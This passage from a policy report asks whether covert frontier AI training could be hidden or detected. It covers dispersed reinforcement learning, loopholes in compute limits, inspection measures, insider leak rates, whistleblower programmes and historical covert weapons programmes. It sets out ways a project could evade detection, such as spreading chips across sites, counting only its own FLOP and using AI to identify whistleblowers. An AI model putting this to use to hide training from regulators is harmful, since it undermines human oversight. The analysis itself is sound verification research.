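The two INTELLECT models come from Prime Intellect, a start-up that promotes decentralised training. For INTELLECT-2, a trusted cluster updated the model while volunteers' computers generated attempts at problems. Sending 62 gigabytes of new parameters to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, and each training step took about 22 minutes, so there was little idle time. The model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose only slightly, from 76.6 to 78.8, and its score on a test of following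 instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the large amount of RL that QwQ-32B, the model they started from, had already been through.

INTELLECT-3 did better, scoring 88.0 on the 2025 AIME against 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, which the base model's own developer trained from the same base. But all of INTELLECT-3's training took place on 512 H200 chips with fast links between them, so it is not evidence that training can be dispersed. It does show that a small cluster can noticeably improve an existing model. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would draw about 0.7 MW, and the whole project took two months.

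Composer 2, a programming model from the AI coding tool company Cursor, is the strongest public evidence that dispersed RL works on a large model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the learner uploaded its parameter changes to ordinary cloud storage after every step, and each distant cluster downloaded them and rebuilt the model. According to Fireworks AI, which ran the attempts, the training used three and sometimes four clusters around the world.

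The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes" per step, compared with about 2,080 gigabytes for the full model at 16 bits per parameter. If a handful means five, sending the changes at the 590 megabits a second that INTELLECT-2 achieved would take just over a minute, and sending the full model would take nearly eight hours.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and close to the 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some of the gain came from extra pretraining on code before RL began. The report doesn't give the number of chips, so we can't tell from Composer 2 whether the method works with 100,000. Composer 2 also used a single training cluster, but even that cluster may not have to be in one place. The paper on sparse updates reports what may be the first demonstration of RL with the learner itself split among sites by a DiLoCo-style method.

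### The same chips in different places

RL would make a project harder to detect overall only if it used less computing than the pretraining it replaced. It did in the first reasoning models, where RL added perhaps 1 percent to the cost of training. Its share has grown a great deal since. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that the leading laboratories are now intensely focused on using more computing for RL. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that Composer 1.5 used more computing for RL than its base model had used for pretraining. However, Composer 1.5 is a specialised model, and the largest developers seldom publish how they divide computing between pretraining and RL.

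RL also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for RL and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of each, and the developer allows 100 days for each stage. At the midpoints of those ranges:

| Stage | Utilisation | H100s needed | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 25% | 46,000 | 60 MW |
| RL | 12.5% | 93,000 | 120 MW |

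With equal FLOP, RL needs twice as many chips as pretraining. A project that skipped pretraining would save a third of the total chip-hours, but it would still need all 93,000 chips for the RL stage unless that stage ran longer.

Reinforcement learning would make the project easier to hide by letting it spread out most of its chips. If the project divided them as INTELLECT-3 did, about 25,000 would update the model and 68,000 would generate attempts. The 25,000 would draw 32 MW, which is still well above the size at which a building becomes hard to pick out. The other 68,000 could be split among fourteen sites of about 5,000 each, with little of the efficiency loss that splitting pretraining may cause. The project would also need ordinary processors to run the checkers (Cursor used hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines per cluster), but these processors attract less attention than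 AI chips.

Researchers disagree about how much computing RL will need in future. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that RL yields roughly a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. In RL on a hard task, it may write a million tokens and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which is at most one bit of information. If tasks keep getting longer, RL would therefore need more chips. Epoch AI answers that there is little data on how RL scales, and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. A bit about how to complete a long task may also be worth far more than a bit about the next word on a web page, so the millionfold figure doesn't mean that RL is a million times less useful.

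### Starting from an existing model

All three models in the table above began with parameters that another developer had published. Anyone who downloads a finished model can skip pretraining and the cluster of closely connected chips it needs. Meta, for instance, has published the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. The heat, construction and chip purchases from Meta's training run would not lead investigators to a project that later used those parameters.

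The disadvantage is that a base model goes out of date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods mostly harness abilities that a model gained in pretraining. He published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so progress on other kinds of text may differ. But if the trend is general, a project that kept an old base model would fall behind quickly.

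In an experiment on a smaller model, Cursor's researchers gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then trained each with an identical RL run. The copies that predicted code better after the extra pretraining also did better in RL. A covert project would therefore have reason to do some pretraining of its own, or to wait for a better published model.

Stealing a current model would close the gap, at least for a while. The thief would need to steal again as frontier models improved, and each theft would give the victim another chance to notice. The thief would also still need chips for the RL that follows.

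### Limits that count one run's FLOP

Laws and treaty proposals use training FLOP as a rough guide to capability, but it was a better guide when most capability came from pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from RL.

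A limit on training compute can include RL, but it has to specify whether to count the FLOP used to generate attempts or only the FLOP used to learn from them. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, a developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP for learning would have used another 4.5 × 10²⁵ on attempts, so counting both would make the total 5.5 times as large. The limit also has to specify whether a run that starts from somebody else's model inherits that model's FLOP. Without a rule that counts them, a project could build on a very large run and report only its own small addition.

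Training on another model's outputs raises the same problem. Before RL, Senghaas and colleagues trained INTELLECT-3 on about 217 billion tokens, including many solutions written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. By the usual formula, with the 12 billion parameters that INTELLECT-3 uses for each token, this took

6 × 12 billion × 217 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a fiftieth of 10²⁴, the strictest proposed limit. The total excludes the computing that had made DeepSeek-R1 a good teacher.

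A model can also improve after training ends if its owner lets it reason for longer before it answers. Limits on training would not cover this. However, longer reasoning takes more chips and power every time someone uses the model, so a secret project that relied on it would have a larger footprint while the model was running.

Even the most advanced models can fall below a compute limit that seems high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A developer could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year with about 8,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

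Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss instead. But Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL at all, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of RL. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting all the computing a company uses to improve its models, and counting doubtful cases as improvement. This fits RL better because the attempts, the learning and the experiments all count, whichever run they belong to. Inspectors would have to account for all of a company's chips, including those it says are serving customers.

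### What inspectors at a known site would need

Some proposals would let data centres keep serving customers while stopping them from training. The simplest way, according to the online essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is to unplug the fast cables between racks of servers. This would cripple ordinary pretraining, but inference could still run at normal internet speeds. Unplugging the cables would hinder RL much less, because the chips generating attempts hardly use them.

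Inspectors would therefore have to establish which model the chips are running and whether that model accounts for nearly all their work. The essay's author thinks that any one of three measures would probably make training impractical with today's methods:

- **Accounting for the work.** Inspectors would have to show that the declared model accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation or memory in use.
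- **Clearing memory.** Every few minutes, the chips would fill their memory with data that inspectors can check, and then reload the declared model. Almost nothing could stay behind, since even a small leftover fraction might hold a model.
- **Recomputing outputs.** Inspectors would record a sample of requests and answers and run them again on the declared model. Answers that didn't match could make up no more than 0.01 percent of the traffic.

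Recomputing is hard because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same request, depending on how the chips order and round their calculations. Prototypes leave about 1 percent of outputs unexplained, so they would need to be 100 times more precise. Baker and colleagues also say verifiers have to control this variation, and they list checking a cluster's internal traffic against its declared work as an unsolved problem.

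The essay was based on only about a week's work and initially concluded that none of the three was clearly feasible at short notice. A later note is more optimistic, especially about recomputing outputs and checking memory, and predicts prototypes within months. All three need on-site equipment or the operator's cooperation, so they would help inspectors under a treaty but not a foreign intelligence service working alone.

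### Measuring how much quieter RL is

Developers could settle how much training compute goes to RL by confidentially telling regulators how many chip-hours each leading model used for pretraining, for generating attempts in RL, and for learning from those attempts. If generating attempts already takes most of the chip-hours, a large single campus is becoming a less reliable sign of frontier training.

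Measuring how much efficiency RL training loses when it is dispersed requires an experiment at scale. A developer could run the same training twice on 10,000 or more chips, once in a single cluster and once across ten distant ones, and compare the time and energy used to reach the same score.

A third test would measure how well outsiders can tell RL generation from ordinary customer use. A cloud company could record the power use and external traffic of 100 similar groups of servers, half serving customers and half generating RL attempts, and ask analysts to sort them. Random guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5 percent of the time. Inspectors would need a much higher score than that before accusing anyone, and they would need to know how much the score fell when the analysts had only the power readings, or when the same servers did both kinds of work.

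## Staff, insiders and leaks

Power readings and network traffic may not show whether a cluster is training a model or serving customers, but some of the people who run it will know. A covert project has to keep all of them quiet, and its chances depend on how many people know, how long the secret has to last, and how often such people talk. The last is by far the hardest to estimate.

### How many people would have to know

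Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500 in July, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart in *OpenAI* (2026). That figure may be out of date, because Republic World's *OpenAI Plans to Double Workforce to 8,000 by 2026* gave the same number several months earlier, when OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

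Many of these people work in sales, support or administration and would not need to know about a secret run. The lists of contributors that developers publish with their models are a better guide. Baker and colleagues counted the names:

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

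The companies define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably leave out most data-centre staff and suppliers. OpenAI's list also omits the Microsoft employees who supported its training hardware.

Here is a rough estimate for a covert project that builds one new site with 100,000 H100s. The first two rows draw on the contributor lists, and the others are guesses.

| Group | People | What they would know |
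|---|---|---|
| Leaders and core researchers | 100–250 | The purpose, scale and results |
| Other engineers | 200–1,000 | Usually enough to work out the purpose |
| Technicians and guards | 150–300 | That a great many AI chips are on the site |
| Builders | 1,000–3,000 | The building's size, power supply and cooling |
| Suppliers and utility staff | Hundreds | Their own orders |
| Financiers, lawyers and officials | 20–100 | The cost, and either the truth or a cover story |

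Between 300 and 1,300 people would know the project's purpose, and a few thousand more would know part of it. An electrician could tell investigators about a building with a suspiciously large power supply, but the investigators would still have to find out what the building was for. A core researcher with the right documents could expose the project alone.

Spreading the project over many sites would require more technicians and guards (the third row). Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, so a single site with 30 posts needs 150. Twenty small sites with five posts each would need 500.

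### A simple model of leaks

Suppose each person who knows the secret has the same small chance p of exposing it in any year, whatever the others do. If n people know it for t years, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the project each year, the chance of at least one leak over three years is about 26 percent with 1,000 people and 95 percent with 10,000.

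People who leave the project still know the secret, so n keeps growing if the project replaces them. If 1,000 people work on it and a fifth of them leave and are replaced each year, people will have held the secret for a total of about 3,900 person-years after three years, instead of 3,000, and the chance of a leak rises from 26 to 32 percent. Former staff may also feel freer to talk.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to estimate p from three real scandals. They are PRISM, the American internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after a cure existed; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods.

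| Case | People | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 245,000) |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 238,000) |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 4,100) |

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent, and worked backwards to p. He used the PRISM rate for his main results in order to be generous to conspirators. Over three years, the simple model gives these chances of a leak:

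| People who know | PRISM rate | 1 in 10,000 | FBI rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 3% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 95% | 99.9% |

For a project with 1,000 insiders, a leak could be very unlikely or slightly more likely than not, depending on which scandal the leak rate comes from. The model is more informative for a project with 100 insiders, who would probably keep the secret at any of these rates.

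Grimes's own formula is slightly different. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets it out as

chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^n))

The inner bracket is the chance of at least one leak in a year, but the formula uses it as the average number of leaks. A probability can't exceed one, so the formula never gives more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, however many people know. This hardly matters for 1,000 people at the PRISM rate. It matters more for Grimes's estimate that a faked moon landing involving 411,000 people would have a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years, which the simple model shortens to 1.8 years. Grimes later published a correction for groups whose size changes over time, but it doesn't change the results for groups of constant size.

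### Why nobody knows the leak rate

Kurtis Hagen, an independent scholar, criticises these estimates on several grounds in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Assuming a 50 percent chance of a leak makes this bias worse. If only one in ten programmes like PRISM would leak within six years, someone who looked only at PRISM and assumed a 50 percent chance would get a value of p more than six times too high.

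Other errors make p too low. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only about 1,200 knew, the same calculation gives a p of 1 in 10,000, so the first two columns of the table above could describe the same case with different guesses about how many people knew. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may bias p upwards but thinks his inflated headcounts more than offset this. He may be right, but the size of each error is unknown.

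Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and two NSA employees made related disclosures before Snowden. They got much less attention than he did, and Hagen thinks this was because Snowden brought proof. Peter Buxtun also had to try repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study. This objection is weaker when the leak reaches a government searching for a hidden site. An intelligence service doesn't need to convince the public, and it can check a vague tip about a building against thermal images, chip sales and electricity records.

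A secret can also come out too late to matter. If 1,000 people have to keep quiet only for a four-month training run, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking per year, the chance of a leak is about 3 percent. A project that also has to build its site must stay secret for years, whereas one that uses an existing data centre may need only months. Ross adds that arguments from leaks don't rule out a small group that never needs new members.

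### What people at AI companies have disclosed

Outsiders have learned a good deal from people inside the leading AI companies, but little about the size or location of training runs. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a project called Q*, which they feared could be dangerous. Reuters had not seen the letter. Ten months later, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which other reporting linked to Q*. So the public had early warning of an important new method but didn't learn how many chips it used or where they were.

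Accidents can reveal as much as whistleblowers can. In March 2026, Anthropic left a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, publicly accessible online. Anthropic had already trained the model by then, so the leak would have come too late for a government that wanted to stop the training.

Staff can also keep quiet for a long time. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023, and the company told its employees that April. The New York Times revealed the breach to the public in July 2024. By then several hundred people had known for about fifteen months, although most probably had no strong reason to tell anyone.

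Most public warnings from staff have been about priorities and safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". None of these people alleged a secret frontier-scale run. That is only weak evidence against one, because these companies have usually wanted customers and investors to know how fast they were progressing.

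Companies can also use money to discourage staff from talking. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them.

A warning from one insider might not persuade anyone. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that people would dismiss a researcher's online announcement of a dramatic advance as more AI hype. A commenter on the essay replies that whistleblowers would need proof, such as the model's outputs or a large set of internal messages. Proof of a hidden training run could be simpler, since a government can check an address and a chip count.

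### Whistleblower programmes and interviews

Baker and colleagues propose that, under a treaty, each state would let inspectors run a whistleblower programme for its AI workers. Employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, so that they could spot false ones. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to block a particular employee's report. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Inspectors would ask only about compliance, to protect trade secrets.

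Interviews might expose a secret training run even if insiders have agreed on a false story, because some may struggle to tell it convincingly. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about the run and inspectors interview 100 employees at random. The inspectors have about an 88 percent chance of meeting at least one insider. But if each insider they meet has only a 10 percent chance of giving the run away, the chance of discovering it is about 18 percent. Inspectors would therefore gain more from asking better questions, or from choosing people with access to the largest clusters, than from simply reaching one insider. Baker and colleagues say reliable lie detectors would help but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

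Both methods would also make the chip-monitoring devices still being developed harder to defeat. Tampering with a monitored chip, for instance, could create more insiders, because it might require help from engineers and factory staff. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip manufacturer would normally know about any change to an existing design.

Some laws already protect whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, which leaves out technicians, builders and most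 engineers. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

These laws could help expose a company that is hiding a run from its own government. They would not help an employee of a secret state programme, whose government already knows about it and would probably treat a report to foreign inspectors as spying. A treaty would have to give such employees an explicit right to talk to inspectors. Even then, employees might not trust the treaty to protect them, and foreign intelligence services might learn more by recruiting them secretly.

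### Loyalty, fear and smaller teams

A covert project can reduce the number of people who know its purpose by dividing the work into compartments. Most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. An AI project could probably keep its purpose from builders and suppliers in the same way. The engineers who run the training would be harder to mislead, because they need to see the model's results to diagnose problems.

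States have ways to lower p that companies lack. They can recruit people who believe in the programme, keep them on a closed site and threaten them with prison. But threats don't prevent accidental leaks, and a harsh regime could put off the best researchers or give them a reason to defect. In a secret military programme, p may well be far below 1 in 10,000, but the three scandals Grimes used can't show this because none was a closed weapons project.

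Automation could cut the number of insiders further. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that by August 2026 interactive AI agents logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company also produced more code per person and filled a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior staff. If each insider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each year, and AI let 100 people do work that once took 1,000, the chance of a leak over three years would fall from 26 to 3 percent.

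So far this has not made Anthropic smaller. Its staff grew 5.6-fold in the same 21 months in which EconoTimes recorded its growth, because the company was also expanding its business. A covert project has no customers to serve, so it might well use AI to stay small. The number of people a developer needs for one frontier run would be a better measure, but the leading companies don't publish it.

Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. People who direct agents may therefore know less about a project's details than people who once did the work themselves. But the agents' logs could give a whistleblower an unusually complete record to copy.

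AI may lower p as well as n, and monitoring the remaining staff is only one way it could do so. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could use AI to identify likely whistleblowers, and that AI assistants could let separate teams cooperate without learning each other's secrets. The company could also erase the memories of its AI workers. The essay offers no evidence that anyone has done any of this on such a scale, and one of its reviewers doubted that companies would reorganise so quickly.

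A project that automated its research would still need some people. Baker and colleagues expect it to need leaders, staff to build and maintain its data centres, and possibly people to oversee its AI systems. In the rough estimate above, replacing most of the engineers would still leave the 150 or more technicians and guards. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A cheating state could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it could become a whistleblower.

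### Hiring and silence as clues

A project can attract attention before anyone leaks information about it. Foreign analysts can follow job advertisements, recruiters' approaches and the movements of well-known researchers. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reported in March that the Financial Times had learned of OpenAI's plan to almost double its workforce. OpenAI had little need to hide that plan, so the example shows only that large hiring drives are easy to notice when nobody disguises them.

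Researchers who stop publishing can be another clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. Such a gap is a weaker signal in AI today because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret. People also stop publishing for ordinary reasons. If analysts followed 10,000 authors and 5 percent normally stopped each year, a project that recruited 100 of them would raise the number who stopped from 500 to about 600. Analysts could easily mistake that for a change in fashion or company policy, unless the additional researchers came from the same few laboratories or shared a rare speciality.

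Automation could make leaks from a covert project less likely but make its researchers' disappearance easier to notice. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more people with long experience because AI has raised the value of their intuition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. If a covert project hired the same way, it would have fewer people to keep quiet, but a larger share of them would be experienced researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence.

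## How long states have kept large secret programmes hidden

Nobody knows how often the staff of a secret AI project would leak information, but historians know roughly when rival states discovered several large secret weapons programmes. The states running those programmes controlled their own police, press and building permits, as a state hiding AI training would.

### Six programmes and how others found them

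The delay in this table runs from the start of the work until an opposing government, or inspectors acting for several governments, knew the work's purpose. Many of the dates are approximate, and intelligence agencies may have known earlier than they admitted.

| Programme | Scale | Start | Found | By whom and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | About 130,000 workers at its peak; $2 billion at the time | 1942 | 1943 | Soviet Union, from spies | About 1 year |
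| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff | 1973 | 1989 | Britain, from a defector | 16 years |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 27,000 staff; $5–10 billion | 1982 | 1991 | UN inspectors, after a military defeat and a defection | 9 years |
| Natanz (Iran) | Space for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2000 | 2002 | Iranian dissidents, and probably US intelligence before them | About 2 years |
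| Al Kibar (Syria) | One reactor | 2001 | 2007 | US and Israeli intelligence, from photographs taken inside | 6 years |
| Fordow (Iran) | Space for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence | 3 years or less |

The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from its own public for longer than from the Soviet Union. Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan in August 1945, and even Harry Truman knew very little about it while vice-president. But Soviet agents were reporting on British atomic research in 1941, before the American project began, and on the American work by 1943. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, later gave them the design of the plutonium bomb. They acted independently, so the Soviet Union could be fairly sure the design was genuine. British and American investigators did not identify Fuchs as a spy until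 1949.

The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme from the West for about 16 years. It agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons, but a year later it began greatly expanding its programme through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Britain learned the real scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected.

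Iraq came closest to hiding something that needed as much power as a large AI data centre. Davis and Kay, who were inspectors there after the Gulf War, describe what they saw in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). Iraq's main method of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that bombs need) used enormous magnets. The plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had a 175 MW substation, more than enough to power 100,000 H100s and their servers. Buried cables brought in the electricity. The plant had no visible defences because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings, and Iraq then used the plans to build a copy 500 km away.

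During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts thought Iraq's Tarmiya site might be a missile factory or a plant for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq had actually built it to enrich uranium with magnets, a Manhattan Project method that few experts had expected anyone to use because they considered it unpromising. An engineer who claimed to have worked on the magnets defected in May 1991, and in June UN inspectors photographed a convoy of about 100 trucks taking equipment away. Only 8 of the 70 separators planned for the main building were running when the war began, so Tarmiya gave off far less heat than a data centre with the same power supply would have.

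Iraq also hid work at a site that inspectors already knew about, which is the nuclear version of hidden use. It developed the magnets at Tuwaitha, a declared research centre where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear sites, was inspecting two reactors. The inspectors' job was to check the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, and they did not look for anything else.

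Iran kept its centrifuge work hidden for about 17 years, from 1985 until August 2002, when a dissident group announced the existence of the enrichment plant at Natanz. By March 2003 the head of the IAEA was telling its governing board that Iran still had to explain several matters. Iran's two enrichment plants were hidden for less time than the programme itself. Iran declared the second plant, Fordow, which is inside a mountain, in September 2009, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had already found it.

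*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how American officials found the reactor. By 2003 they thought that North Korean specialists were probably helping Syria with nuclear work, but they didn't know where. In 2005 they learned which region to search, and satellite images of it showed a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. The building had no visible cooling system or heavy electrical supply, and Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof that hid its resemblance to a North Korean reactor. In spring 2007 the officials obtained dozens of handheld photographs of the building's interior and exterior, some of which showed the tubes for the reactor's fuel and control rods. They matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the satellite images. Israel bombed the reactor that September, shortly before it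 was ready to run. Seven months later, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) publicly confirmed that the building had been a reactor.

### Spies and defectors more often than satellites

As far as the public record shows, no government identified any of these programmes from satellite images alone. At Al Kibar, analysts found the building in images only after other intelligence had narrowed the search, and the images couldn't show what it was. In Iraq, images helped inspectors follow equipment that the Iraqis were already moving, but inspectors got into Tarmiya only because of a war. Human sources were decisive in the Soviet and American cases and very important in Iraq.

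Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of AI verification by Baker and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about inspectors in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The IAEA has investigated secret nuclear facilities that turned out to be real in four states, but routine inspections weren't the main way it found any of them. Until the 1990s, those inspections weren't designed to look for secret facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated mainly because intelligence agencies had told it where to look. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council.

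The programmes that looked like ordinary industry seem to have been particularly hard to recognise. Biopreparat claimed to be a medical organisation, which helped it last 16 years. The US military left Iraq's Furat centrifuge site alone during the Gulf War because it thought the site was "a general industrial facility", a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991). GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997) found that American agencies had missed some of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical sites. These cases suggest that a secret AI data centre would be hard to find by its appearance.

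Like the scandals that Grimes studied, these cases all came to light, so they make detection look quicker than it is. Suppose every secret programme has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, so discovery takes ten years on average. Among programmes that began ten years ago, rivals would have found about 65 percent, after an average of 4.6 years. The other 35 percent would be missing from the record.

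Baker gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. States often build bombs for deterrence or prestige, so they have a motive to reveal them, and new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. South Africa, for instance, announced its six bombs in 1993, after dismantling them. These reasons apply less well to AI. A state could use a secret model for research, hacking or weapons design without telling anyone, and might lose its lead by revealing it.

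### The programme that was not there

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 largely because they believed the country still had banned weapons programmes. The WMD Commission (2005), an inquiry appointed by President Bush, concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It reported that investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991, and no stocks of biological weapons.

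Some of the errors came from purchase records and informants, which might also be used to expose a secret AI project. American analysts thought that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the tubes were for artillery rockets. An Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons factories. An analyst who sees a state buy 50,000 chips through a front company could similarly wrongly infer a secret AI project, since the buyer may only be avoiding export controls.

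Inspectors assessed Iraq more accurately than the intelligence agencies did. They returned in November 2002 and reported before the invasion that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Ten years earlier, an IAEA team had searched a site in Iraq where the UN suspected an underground reactor and found no underground facility. On-site inspections can show that a state is wrongly suspected, which more satellite images usually can't. An AI treaty without inspections would leave governments to choose between ignoring their suspicions and acting on them.

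### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence with no real equivalent in AI. Enrichment scatters distinctive uranium particles, which the IAEA found at three suspected sites in Iran and which Iran struggled to explain. Bomb tests shake the ground, and all six of North Korea's known tests were detected by a worldwide network planned to have 300 sensor stations. A finished AI model gives off no such signal, and its developer can erase the chips or move them to another building.

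The photographs from inside Al Kibar proved that it was a reactor, because a reactor is recognisable from the inside. Similar photographs of a data centre would show rows of servers and perhaps what kind of chips they held. That would be enough to prove a violation of a treaty that required states to declare every large cluster, but not of one that allowed the cluster and limited what it could train. A state could also build large data centres legally and decide later whether to break the rules. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe the nuclear form of this strategy, called "hedging", in which a state builds up its abilities under cover of a civilian programme.

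The supply chain favours people looking for secret AI projects. Baker points out that few companies can make advanced chips, whereas uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places. Iraq's nuclear programme suggests that the choice of suppliers matters. Davis and Kay report that Iraq rejected one enrichment method partly because it didn't think it could buy the supplies without attracting attention. It chose a method that used magnets instead, because any research laboratory could buy the parts. It ordered the largest iron pieces from Europe in a rough form and finished them at home. A covert AI project can't replace advanced chips with ordinary parts in this way, although it could use smuggled, stockpiled or home-made chips.

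Chips also become obsolete much faster than bomb material. Plutonium made in secret remains usable for decades, so a state can collect it slowly. If the computing power used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, a hidden stock of chips that could match the frontier today could supply only a twenty-fifth of the computing power needed in two years. A state that wanted to keep up would have to buy more chips repeatedly, and each purchase would be another chance for someone to notice. This is much less help in detecting a project that aims at a fixed level of capability.

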